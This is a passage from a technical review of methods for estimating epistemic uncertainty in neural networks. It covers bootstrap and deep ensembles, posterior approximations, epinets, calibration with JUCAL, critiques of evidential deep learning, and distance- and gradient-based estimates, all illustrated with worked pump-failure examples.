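The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, varies the data. From n records, an analyst draws n at random with replacement, fits a predictor to them, and repeats this many times. The fitted predictors are plausible because they approximate those that other samples of the same size might have produced. With five failures among ten pumps, the refitted failure rates have a variance of 0.25/10 = 0.025. Bayes' rule, starting with equal weight on every rate, gave a variance of about 0.019.

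Jain and Bates (2025) proved in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that the two approaches converge. Their algorithm gives each record a random weight, trains a predictor on the weighted data, and repeats this many times. Its estimate is the epistemic term of the entropy split. As the data grow, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability p, both approach V/(2p(1 − p)), where V is the variance of the fitted probability. If 500 of 1,000 pumps fail, V is 0.00025 and the mutual information is about 0.0005 nats.

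The proof requires a model class that contains the truth and parameters that the data can uniquely determine. Neural networks violate the second condition, since different weights can give identical forecasts. The result also offers little guidance for small datasets, where epistemic uncertainty matters most. As with the Bayesian bootstrap, if the data consist of two tests that both failed, the predictors show no spread.

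Each refit requires a full training run. An ordinary bootstrap sample also contains only about 63% of the distinct records, which may harm a network that needs all the available data. Jain and Bates gave the records random weights instead, partly so that the network would still train on every record.

### Deep ensembles

In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained every network on the same data and relied on the randomness of training to make the networks differ. They found that resampling the data as well made their results worse.

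1. Choose a network design and a number of members, M. Their default was five.
2. Give each member different random starting weights.
3. Train each member separately on the whole dataset, shuffled in its own random order, to minimise the log loss.
4. For a new input, record the probabilities that each member gives.
5. Average these probabilities to get the mean forecast.
6. Calculate the entropy of the mean forecast.
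7. Calculate the entropy of each member's forecast and average the results.
8. Subtract the average from step 7 from the entropy in step 6.

Suppose five ensemble members predict that a pump will fail with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The mean forecast is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.611 nats. The members' own entropies average 0.561 nats, and the difference, 0.050 nats, measures their disagreement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured disagreement by summing the members' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the mean forecast, which gives 0.252 nats, five times as much.

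For a continuous quantity, each member predicts a mean and a variance, and the analyst uses the variance split. Members that predict only a single value provide no noise term. In a test with 20 points from a noisy cubic curve, the spread of five single-value networks gave a poorer estimate of the uncertainty than networks that also learned the variance did.

The members count as plausible because each fits the training data about as well as the single network an analyst would otherwise use. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, summarise the usual explanation for why they differ. A large network has many regions of weights that fit the data well, separated by weights that fit poorly, and different starting points lead to different regions. The procedure does not ensure that the members are equally credible, as weighting them equally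 assumes, or that five members cover the alternatives. If a tenth of all training runs would produce a contrary forecast, five runs would miss it 59% of the time.

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and M times as much storage as a single network. Running the members in parallel saves time but not computation. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), an ensemble still typically takes less computation than sampling from the posterior.

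Averaging improves forecasts. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' ImageNet test, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. When they gave letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, the entropy of the mean forecast rose as the ensemble grew. Both tests measured the mean forecast, so they are only indirect evidence about disagreement. The researchers examined disagreement by looking at examples, and found that the members agreed most about the letter I, which resembles a 1.

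Jain and Bates asked how much of the bootstrap's spread a deep ensemble reproduces. They resampled the data several times and trained several networks on each resample to separate the effect of the data from the effect of the random seeds. The table gives the average size of two quantities relative to the effect of the seeds.

| Task | Effect of resampling | Deep ensemble's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
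| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Seeds contributed more than resampling in every task, and deep ensembles captured most of the seed component. By these figures, a deep ensemble captures roughly 78% of the bootstrap estimate for the small photographs and 54% for the skin lesions.

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles succeed because they capture the larger part of an uncertainty estimate that is correct for large datasets. The theorem supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it assumes that each dataset has one best fit. If training always found that fit, changing the seed would not change the predictor. The experiments show that seeds produce most of the spread in practice, but they don't show that the spread has the size Bayes' rule would give.

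### Approximations to the posterior

Other methods are designed to sample from the posterior over a network's weights with little computation. Monte Carlo dropout is the simplest. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, so that units rely less on one another. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when making forecasts. Each pass through the network then uses a different random subset of units, and the analyst treats the passes as members of an ensemble. This requires only one training run, plus perhaps a few dozen passes for each forecast.

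Gal and Ghahramani justified using dropout to produce plausible predictors by showing that training with it fits an approximation to the posterior. However, the fraction of units switched off is normally fixed, and Osband and colleagues proved that in this case copying every record in a dataset any number of times leaves the spread of dropout forecasts unchanged. For example, a hundred copies of a dataset with five failures among ten pumps give 500 failures among a thousand. Under Bayes' rule, the variance between predictors falls from 0.019 to 0.00025, while under dropout it stays the same. Later versions improve the approximation by learning the fraction from the data, although Osband and colleagues note that nobody has shown how quickly it improves.

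The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from their best values. It then treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred on those values, narrow in directions where the fit worsens quickly. For example, if five of ten pumps fail, the best estimate of the failure rate is 0.5 and the curvature of the log probability there is 10/(0.5 × 0.5) = 40, so the approximate variance is 1/40 = 0.025. With a hundred times the data and the same proportion of failures, the approximate variance is 0.00025.

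Analysts often apply the method only to a network's last layer. This can be done after ordinary training with little extra computation, but it leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. A single normal distribution also has only one peak, so in case B, where the plausible predictors are 0.9 and 0.1, an approximation centred on one of them would miss the other. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the same weakness in dropout and in variational inference, which usually fits a separate normal distribution to each weight. They conclude that such methods tend to underestimate epistemic uncertainty and have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in comparative tests.

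Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which include Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, do not assume a fixed shape for the posterior. They move randomly through the space of weights, under rules that make the time spent in each region proportional to its posterior probability. Given enough steps, the visited weights are draws from the true posterior. For a large network, this usually takes too much computation to be practical, and a chain may stay near one peak for a very long time. Researchers therefore use these methods mainly on smaller problems, as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

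Other methods try to produce an ensemble with the resources needed for one network. Snapshot ensembles save several versions of a network during a single training run. In BatchEnsemble, all members share one large table of weights, and each member rescales its rows and columns differently. Gillis and Trappenberg find that sharing limits how much the members can differ in both methods. They cite recent work in which BatchEnsemble's members gave nearly identical forecasts and behaved like a single model. Agreement among such members is therefore weak evidence of how well the data determine the answer.

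### Randomized priors

None of the ensemble methods described so far lets an analyst specify how much the predictors should differ where there are no data. Osband and colleagues met this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. If the program has not received any reward, a bootstrap ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere. Its members then agree about actions that the program has never tried, and nothing leads the program to explore them.

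Their solution builds on a method that samples from an exact posterior by fitting a model repeatedly. In the bearing example, each repetition draws a line from the prior, with intercept ã and slope b̃, and adds fresh random noise with a variance of 1 to each of the eight temperatures. It then finds the line that minimises the squared errors plus the squared distance of its intercept and slope from ã and b̃. The fitted intercept is the sum of the eight altered temperatures and ã, divided by nine. Over many repetitions, its variance is (8 + 1)/81 = 1/9, which equals the posterior variance.

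If every fit were pulled towards zero instead of towards a random draw, the variance would be 8/81, or 0.099, instead of 0.111. The random draw makes little difference with eight tests, but with no tests the variance is 1 with the draw and 0 without it.

For neural networks, each member is the sum of two networks. One is a randomly generated "prior function" that never changes, and the other learns a correction that makes the sum fit the data. Suppose the only observation is a temperature of 0 at x = 0. One member's prior function gives 0.5 there and 2 at x = 5, while another's gives −0.3 and −1. The learned corrections at x = 0 must be −0.5 and 0.3. If the corrections are the same at x = 5, the members predict 1.5 and −0.7 there, although both predict 0 at x = 0. A flexible network could learn a correction that also cancels its prior function at x = 5, but fitting the data doesn't require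 it.

Osband and colleagues found that ensembles with prior functions worked significantly better than ensembles without them. They also did better than pulling each network's weights towards a random draw, possibly because a prior is easier to impose on a few outputs than on a huge number of weights. The match with Bayes' rule is exact only for linear models with normal noise. For other models, the spread of predictions far from the data depends heavily on the size of the prior functions, which someone has to choose. A plain deep ensemble involves a similar but less obvious choice, the scale of its random starting weights.

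### Searching for a predictor that disagrees

An analyst can search for disagreement directly instead of relying on random variation to produce it. For a chosen input, the analyst looks for the predictors that give the highest and lowest forecasts while still fitting the training data within a set tolerance. This gives the range of forecasts across the Rashomon set at that input, without weighting the predictors.

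The bearing example again has an exact answer. Suppose the tolerance admits every line whose total squared error is at most 4 above the minimum. The observed temperatures are then at least 0.135 times as probable under each admitted line as under the best line. At x, the predictions of the admitted lines differ from the best line's by at most √((1 + x²)/2) degrees, which is 0.71 at x = 0, 2.24 at x = 3 and 7.11 at x = 10.

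With neural networks, the analyst trains one copy to raise the forecast at the chosen input and another to lower it, and penalises both if they fit the training data less well. This search can find a rare contrary predictor that five random runs would probably miss. But the analyst has to run a new pair of searches for each input, so the method takes a lot of computation when there are many forecasts to check. A very flexible network may be able to fit the training data and still give almost any answer elsewhere. The range between the two forecasts then mostly reflects the limits the analyst set on the network's complexity. Stopping a search too early also makes the range too narrow.

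### The epinet

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues combined prior functions with a design that doesn't need separate ensemble members. An ordinary "base" network produces a score for each category. The epinet, a much smaller network, adds a correction to each score before the scores become probabilities. It receives features from the base network and a random index z, which is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each value of z gives a different complete predictor, so z identifies a predictor as a member's number does in an ensemble.

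The correction has two parts:

scores = base(x) + learnable part(features, z) + fixed prior part(features, z).

The fixed part is a random network that makes the forecasts vary with z before training. The learnable part starts near zero. During training, the program draws values of z and adjusts the learnable part so that the sum fits the data for all of them. The learnable part cancels most of the variation where data are plentiful but leaves it elsewhere. Osband and colleagues proved that, in the linear case with normal noise, the forecasts approach those of the exact posterior as the index z gets longer.

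A "stopped gradient" keeps errors traced through the epinet from changing the base network. Training normally traces an error back through every calculation that contributed to it and adjusts all the weights involved, but here it treats the features that enter the epinet as constants. The researchers found that this gave more reliable results on new data. An analyst can also add an epinet to a trained network without retraining that network. To get a hundred forecasts for a photograph, the analyst runs the large base network once and the small epinet a hundred times.

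The main test, from around 2022, used ImageNet and ResNets, a standard family of image networks at the time. Osband and colleagues trained 100 copies of a 50-layer ResNet and formed ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 members. They compared these with epinets attached to trained ResNets. Each epinet used an index of 30 numbers and had a learnable part with one hidden layer of 50 units. Adding the epinet hardly changed the accuracy of single forecasts. On joint log loss, which measures whether forecasts for several labels depend on one another as they should, the ResNet with an epinet beat the 100-member ensemble by a wide margin, though it had fewer weights in total than two ensemble members.

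The ensembles in that comparison had no prior functions, and the joint test used copied labels, so a forecaster scored better if it treated all uncertainty about a photograph as epistemic. In Johnson and colleagues' test with independent labels, the epinet underestimated its own error. The ImageNet result shows that a small added network can produce useful dependence between forecasts with very little extra compute, but the amount of dependence may not be right for other kinds of data.

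### How many members, and what should vary

Recent work mostly supports small ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg say that five members is common and that returns diminish beyond that. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used five, seven or ten networks and reports no appreciable improvement above ten. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026), four members generally estimated epistemic uncertainty as well as ten did on a multiple-choice task.

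Ensembles can have more members for the same compute when the members share most of their weights. In *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026), which concerns models of atomic energies and forces, 32 members were enough for stable average results on all five datasets. On one of them, though, training sometimes gave a badly calibrated spread even with 64 members.

Such tests usually average over many inputs, but the spread at a single input is much less certain. If members' forecasts follow a normal distribution, the variance estimated from M of them has a typical relative error of √(2/(M − 1)), which is 71% with five members, 47% with ten and 25% with 32. With five members, dividing the sum of squared distances by M also makes the estimate a fifth too low on average. Five members may therefore be enough to improve a forecast or compare groups of inputs, but not to say whether one pump's epistemic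 uncertainty is twice another's.

Adding members to an ensemble doesn't help if they all make similar mistakes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give a narrow spread even when their shared forecast is wrong. Researchers disagree about how best to make members differ. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) criticises ordinary ensembles because their disagreement comes only from random starting weights. In *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026), bootstrap resampling was the best of four strategies at producing diverse members, and it gave the largest epistemic share of uncertainty for two of three biomarkers.

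This finding and two that seem to conflict with it come from tests that measured different things. The Alzheimer's study measured diversity. Jain and Bates divided the spread among its sources and found that seeds mattered more than resampling. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues scored the mean forecast and found resampling harmful. Resampling can increase disagreement while making each member less accurate. None of these tests establishes which source gives a spread of the right size.

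### Calibrating the spread

The size of the spread needs checking because it depends on choices that nobody makes with uncertainty in mind. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that under some conditions an ensemble's variance is just noise from its random starting weights, on a scale set by whoever configures the training. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, write that restraining a network's complexity too strongly usually makes an ensemble overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

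Temperature scaling, the standard correction, can't fix such an imbalance. It divides a forecast's scores by a constant, the temperature, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 moves every forecast towards even odds, and one below 1 does the opposite. When applied to the mean forecast, temperature scaling gives two inputs with the same mean the same correction, even if the members disagree much more about one of them.

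JUCAL, short for Joint Uncertainty Calibration, uses two constants. The first, c₁, is a temperature applied to every member. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the distance between the members' scores and their mean. If member m gives the score f and the members' mean score is f̄, the new score is

[(1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ f]/c₁.

The method converts the new scores to probabilities and averages them over the members. It tries many pairs of constants on the held-out data and keeps the pair with the lowest log loss.

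Suppose two members both give one pump a failure probability of 0.9, and give a second pump probabilities of 0.99 and 0.81. The mean forecast is 0.9 for both pumps. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the forecast for the first pump stays the same because the members agree, so there is no distance between them to stretch. For the second pump, stretching that distance changes the members' probabilities to 0.998 and 0.469, and the mean forecast falls to 0.73, so disagreement now makes the forecast less confident.

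Heiss and colleagues tested the method on six text-classification datasets, each in a full version and a version with a tenth of the data. They used ensembles of 5 or 50 language models that other researchers had trained using 3,800 hours of graphics-processor time. Finding the constants took a few minutes on ordinary processors. JUCAL reduced the log loss by up to 15%. The number of categories that a forecast had to list to include the right one with high confidence also fell by up to 20%. On most datasets, five members with JUCAL did better than 50 with temperature scaling, while using about a tenth of the computation per forecast.

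Heiss and colleagues also checked whether the two kinds of uncertainty behaved as expected when the training data increased tenfold. Epistemic uncertainty fell on all six datasets with 50 members and on five of the six with five members, while aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent fall. This result is encouraging but a weak test of the split, because a term can fall with more data and still be several times too large or too small. They call their results preliminary and note that they had rather large datasets for choosing the constants.

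The same two constants apply to every input, so the method depends on the held-out data resembling later cases. If all the members give the same wrong forecast, there is no disagreement for c₂ to scale.

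## Estimating ignorance from a single predictor

Ensembles take a lot of computation, and disagreement between their members cannot reveal an error that they all share. *probly* (2026) gives the computation needed for repeated training runs and forecasts as the main reason to estimate uncertainty from one network. But a single network trained on the same records will usually make the same mistake as the ensemble, so a method can detect the mistake only with further information, such as how far the pump lies from the training data or how large the network's past errors were.

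### Networks that return a second-order distribution

In evidential deep learning, one network returns a second-order distribution directly. For a yes-or-no outcome this is usually a beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a for failure and b for survival. Its density at a failure rate p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹.

The mean forecast of failure is m = a/(a + b), and the variance of the failure rate is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). Setting a = b = 1 gives every failure rate equal weight at the start. Bayes' rule then adds 1 to a for each failure and 1 to b for each survival. Researchers therefore call a and b pseudo-counts and treat their sum, the concentration, as the amount of evidence behind a forecast.

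| a and b | Mean forecast | Variance | Mutual information | Equivalent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.193 | no pumps |
| 6 and 6 | 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 5 failures in 10 |
| 501 and 501 | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 0.0005 | 500 failures in 1,000 |

For more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution has a parameter αₖ for each outcome k, and its density at probabilities pₖ is proportional to the product of the terms pₖ^(αₖ − 1). The forecast for an outcome is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters. The parameters (2, 2, 2) and (20, 20, 20) both give each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, but the larger parameters concentrate the distribution much more tightly around that forecast.

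These distributions can't take every shape. To match the variance of 0.16 in case B, a and b must both be about 0.28, and the density then piles up at 0 and 1 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) mention in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that some designs keep every parameter at 1 or above. With a mean forecast of 0.5, such a network can't return a variance above 0.083, about half the value in case B.

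Training has to make the parameters large where data are plentiful and small elsewhere. Malinin and Gales (2018) proposed prior networks, which are trained to output a distribution concentrated on the recorded label for ordinary records and a flat one for examples chosen to be unfamiliar. Sensoy and colleagues' method of the same year, which gave evidential deep learning its name, needs no unfamiliar examples. It averages the squared error over the second-order distribution and adds a penalty for departing from a flat distribution. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), Shen, Ryu and colleagues proved that these and several later training objectives are versions of a single objective, despite their different justifications.

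### Why one label scores only the mean forecast

Training data contain outcomes, not outcome probabilities. Suppose a forecaster in case B reports a weight of one half on each of 0.9 and 0.1, and the pump then fails. If we score this report by the log loss of its mean forecast, it gets −ln 0.5 = 0.693. A forecaster in case A, who puts all the weight on 0.5, gets the same score. The scores also match if the pump survives, so training on this loss can't favour either report.

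The other common loss averages the log losses of the individual predictors. In case B this gives (0.105 + 2.303)/2 = 1.204, whether the pump fails or survives. Putting all the weight on 0.5 gives 0.693, so expressing doubt raises the forecaster's loss by 0.511 nats.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, proved that for any convex loss, including log loss and squared error, a distribution over probabilities with all its weight on one point achieves the lowest average loss, regardless of the amount of data. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the loss at the average probability is never higher than the average of the losses.

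Jürgens and colleagues extended the analysis to counts and continuous quantities and showed both problems in practice. They trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 records, changing only the random starting weights. When they scored the mean forecast, the networks ended with widely different values of a and b. When they averaged the losses, both parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as expected if the best distribution is a single point.

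In a later paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any other loss could work. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting a second-order distribution R when the outcome is y. A forecaster whose actual belief is the distribution Q expects outcome y with probability m(y), the mean forecast under Q, and so expects a loss of

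Σ m(y) L(R, y).

The belief Q affects this sum only through its mean. Forecasters in cases A and B therefore expect the same loss from every report, so the same reports are best for both.

The paper's formal theorem is the stronger claim that, under certain conditions, a faithful report doesn't even minimise the loss. This is too broad, because the squared error of the mean forecast meets one of those conditions and a faithful report does minimise it. But so does every other report with the same mean, so the loss still gives no incentive to state the right spread.

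Scoring two independent labels for the same design jointly, as in Johnson and colleagues' method, helps a predictor estimate its epistemic uncertainty. Even ten records of the same design don't help if training scores them one at a time and adds up the losses. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty from single labels has to be Bayesian and requires a prior, which influences how much uncertainty remains.

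### How the penalty sets the spread

Evidential methods avoid complete certainty by adding a penalty, with a weight λ, for departing from the flat distribution. If a share f of the pumps fail and the loss is the average log loss, the analysis by Shen and colleagues implies that training aims at

a = 1 + f/λ and b = 1 + (1 − f)/λ.

The number of records does not appear in these formulas. The table compares the resulting variance with the variance under Bayes' rule.

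| Data | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 10 pumps | 0.019 | 0.0024 | 0.019 |
| 500 failures in 1,000 pumps | 0.019 | 0.0024 | 0.00025 |

In effect, 1/λ replaces the number of pumps. The penalty can also distort the forecast. If 90% of pumps fail and λ = 0.1, the parameters are 10 and 2, and the forecast is 0.83 instead of 0.9. Bengs and colleagues observe that an analyst could lower λ as data accumulate, but then the analyst would be setting the uncertainty, rather than the predictor learning it. A single λ also applies to every input, although some kinds of pump have many records and others have few.

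Shen and colleagues found the same behaviour in networks trained on photographs. As the training set grew, accuracy improved but the average mutual information hardly changed. The aleatoric term varied with λ, although the randomness in the labels did not depend on λ.

Jürgens and colleagues compared the spread from evidential networks with a reference, the spread of forecasts from ordinary networks trained on many fresh datasets of the same size. In one simulation, they estimated the reference from 100 datasets, and the probability of a positive label followed a smooth curve between 0.5 and 0.9 over the range of the training data. The evidential networks' spread differed substantially from the reference, especially outside that range, and no value of λ they tried, from 0.001 to 0.5, eliminated the difference. They describe the penalty as fixing an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples.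 The reference is variation among predictors, so the comparison will not persuade someone who rejects such variation as the standard. The failure of the evidential networks' spread to shrink with more data is harder to dismiss, because it conflicts with what nearly everyone means by epistemic uncertainty.

The 2022 paper's treatment of the penalty has weaknesses. Shen and colleagues point out that its proofs take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to be zero, when it is minus infinity. With the correct value, any positive λ gives complete certainty an infinite penalty, so complete certainty can't be the best report even when λ is small. The paper's simulation also shows uncertainty falling as data accumulate. For a fair coin and λ = 0.1, the entropy of the second-order distribution fell from 7.4 bits after ten tosses to 1.6 bits after 100,000. The entropy was nearly the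 same for λ = 0.1 with 1,000 tosses (4.87) as for λ = 1 with 10,000 (4.94), as if the simulation had counted the penalty once for the whole dataset instead of once per toss. A penalty counted once has less influence as data accumulate, like an ordinary prior. The proof for losses without a penalty does not depend on either point.

### What evidential networks can still do

Evidential methods often do well at detecting inputs unlike the training data. Jürgens and colleagues explain that this task requires only that unfamiliar inputs receive higher uncertainty than familiar ones, so the absolute values don't matter.

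Shen and colleagues compare evidential networks to detectors that learn to assign low "energy" to familiar inputs and high energy to unfamiliar ones. The sum of the pseudo-counts works the same way with the direction reversed, so it is high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. They trained networks on small photographs and tested whether the uncertainty picked out images from four other collections. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 steadily improved detection. At the lowest value, the target for a familiar photograph is about 10,000 pseudo-counts, however many similar photographs the network has seen. A network can therefore detect unfamiliar images well even if the size of its uncertainty estimate is meaningless.

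Some practitioners accept the criticism and use the methods anyway. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) treats evidential learning as a heuristic, and combines an entropy penalty with early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. This can give a useful ranking, but the spread then also depends on another arbitrary choice, when to stop training. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the training signal vanishes when a network assigns no evidence to any outcome, so the network can't learn from the examples it most needs. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) also finds that existing methods lack principled foundations, and derives a new training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing incomplete knowledge.

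Shen and colleagues' remedy is to train several predictors on random subsets of the data, then train one network to reproduce the distribution of their forecasts. In case B, the network would be trained on the forecasts 0.9 and 0.1 rather than on a single failure or survival, so a distribution concentrated on 0.5 would fit badly. This method and a similar one that imitates an ordinary ensemble did better than the standard evidential methods at detecting unfamiliar and misclassified images, particularly on a task with 100 categories. The estimated epistemic uncertainty also fell as the amount of data increased. Each forecast needs only one network, but that network learns the disagreement among the other predictors, which must all be trained first.

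### Distance from the training data

Distance and density methods treat an input as uncertain if it lies far from the training data or in a region with few examples. They can flag a pump even when every available predictor makes the same forecast for it.

Posterior networks, which Charpentier and colleagues introduced in 2020, build this idea into a second-order distribution. One part of the network turns an input into a list of features, and another estimates how densely the training examples of each category occupy that region of feature space. Shen and colleagues give the rule for the pseudo-counts, which for pumps is

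a = 1 + (number of failed pumps) × (density of failed pumps at these features),

with the matching formula for b. Suppose 50 pumps failed and 50 survived. If both densities are 0.2 at a common load, a and b are both 11 and the variance is 0.011. If the densities are 0.0002 at an unusual load, both parameters are 1.01 and the distribution is almost flat, with a variance of 0.083. Ten times as many records would raise the parameters at the common load to 101 but hardly change those at the unusual one. In Shen and colleagues' tests, however, adding a density model brought no clear advantage on photographs, and such models could perform poorly even with a moderate number of features.

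Distance from the data and disagreement among plausible predictors are sometimes equivalent, as in the Gaussian process for bearing temperatures, which assumed that similar loads give similar temperatures. Under other assumptions, they can differ. Suppose a pump fails with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), and the records leave w = 1 and w = 2 plausible. At x = 1, the two predictors give 0.73 and 0.88. At x = 10, far outside the records, they nearly agree, both giving more than 0.9999. Grünefeld and colleagues use a similar example, a linear classifier far from its boundary, to argue that distance alone doesn't determine Bayesian epistemic uncertainty.

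The argument is correct if the formula holds at x = 10. A density method is useful because nobody has checked the formula there. It can warn of a misspecified model class, but it also raises many false alarms about inputs for which extrapolation is safe.

The warning depends on how the method measures distance. A network trained only on pumps in fresh water may learn features that leave out salt, because salt never helped it predict a failure. A pump in salt water would then appear close to the training data. Even when a pump really is similar to those in the training data, its failure rate may be uncertain, because failure rates can change abruptly between pumps with similar descriptions.

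### Predicting the error directly

Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction (DEUP), which Lahlou, Jain and colleagues proposed in 2021, defines the epistemic uncertainty at an input as the predictor's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could achieve there. Bengs and colleagues describe the method as training a second model to predict this excess loss.

The definition uses a standard identity, which Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, state for a wide class of losses. For the log loss it is

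expected loss = entropy of the true probabilities + divergence of the forecast from them.

Someone who knew the true probabilities would have an expected loss equal to the entropy, so the divergence is the extra loss from not knowing them. The table applies this to the two original cases and to an ensemble whose members all make the same mistake.

| Situation | Forecast | True probability | Expected loss | Lowest loss | Excess loss | Mutual information |
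|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Case B | 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Shared error | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0 |

Mutual information is the excess loss that a Bayesian expects, averaged over the plausible predictors. It equals the actual excess loss in case B because the truth is one of those predictors. When the truth lies outside the set, the two differ, and only the actual excess loss reflects the mistake. Alamri and colleagues obtain a similar result with a related loss, also averaged over the plausible predictors. They split it into the two usual terms and a third for the divergence between the mean forecast and the truth. The third term covers errors that the predictors share, but calculating it requires the true probabilities.

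The lowest loss is hard to estimate in DEUP for the same reason. A forecast of 0.5 has a log loss of 0.693 whether or not the pump fails, so the recorded losses are identical in cases A and B. To tell the cases apart, the analyst has to estimate how random the outcomes are, for example from repeated labels. If the analyst instead assumed that pump failures are entirely predictable, the estimated lowest loss would be zero, and DEUP's estimate of ignorance would be the full 0.693 nats in both cases.

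The shared error is easier to find. A forecast of 0.9 implies an expected loss of 0.325, so an average loss of 1.204 on new pumps would show that something is wrong. The second model needs records of these losses from pumps that the first model did not train on, since errors on the training data are misleadingly small. It also has to generalise. If all the recorded errors come from fresh water, the second model can be as wrong about the first model's errors in salt water as the first model is about failures there.

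### Reading the spread from one trained network

An analyst can also estimate how much plausible predictors disagree without producing any of them. The method of Grünefeld and colleagues starts with a trained network and asks how much its forecast would change if its weights moved slightly. The gradient g lists the slope of the forecast with respect to each weight. For small changes in the weights,

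new forecast ≈ old forecast + sum of (slope × change in weight).

If the weights are uncorrelated under the posterior and all have the same variance σ², the forecast's variance is σ²(g₁² + g₂² + …). Grünefeld and colleagues set σ² to 1 and use the sum of squared slopes, called the squared gradient norm, as the epistemic term. The aleatoric term is p(1 − p), where p is the network's own forecast.

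In the pump example, which has a single weight w, the slope is x·p(1 − p). At w = 1, the squared slope is 0.039 for x = 1 and 0.0011 for x = 5, because the forecast at x = 5 is already close to 1 and barely changes with w. Unlike a density method, this method therefore gives low uncertainty to some inputs far from the data.

The assumption of equal variances is drastic. The Laplace approximation estimates the variances from the training data instead, but developers of large language models seldom release those data. Grünefeld and colleagues show that using substitute data can be worse than using none, because it lowers the estimated uncertainty on the topics those data cover. In a test with a text classifier, they compared rankings of inputs by uncertainty with the ranking based on the full training set. The rank correlation was 0.979 with equal variances and 0.920 to 0.962 with variances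 estimated from a single group of topics. They also argue that the training data constrain only a small share of the directions in which a large network's weights can move, which leaves the variances roughly equal in most of the others.

On small artificial classification problems, the estimate's rank correlation with the variance from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. In a separate series of networks of increasing size, the correlation fell at intermediate sizes and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. For predicting a continuous quantity with a nonlinear pattern, the Laplace approximation did better than the estimate, with a correlation of 0.93 against 0.73.

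Although this method uses only one network, it still approximates the variance between predictors. It uses the gradient to make a linear approximation of what the other predictors would forecast. This approximation can fail when the plausible predictors are far apart. Suppose w is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and training has found +1. At x = 2.197, the two values of w give forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1, whose variance is 0.16. The squared slope there is 0.039, so even with σ² set to the true variance of w, which is 1, the method's estimate is only 0.039.

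σ² is usually unknown, which also limits the estimate. It can rank inputs for one network, but its size can't be compared with the aleatoric term or with another network's estimate. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier on the uncertainty estimates of three language models to predict whether answers were correct, it did no better than chance on a fourth model.

They also tested whether the estimates could pick out wrong answers from four language models. Each score below is the probability that a wrong answer receives higher uncertainty than a right one, so 0.5 is chance.

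| Estimate | Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Factual questions (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Aleatoric term | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The gradient method was 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives, not counting the time to generate the answer. The scores varied considerably between models, and Grünefeld and colleagues do not consider the method reliable enough for judging individual answers. They suggest that it works better where a popular answer competes with a true one. On a factual question, a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and small changes to its weights may not change that answer.

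## The decision-theoretic objection and the meaning of "reducible"

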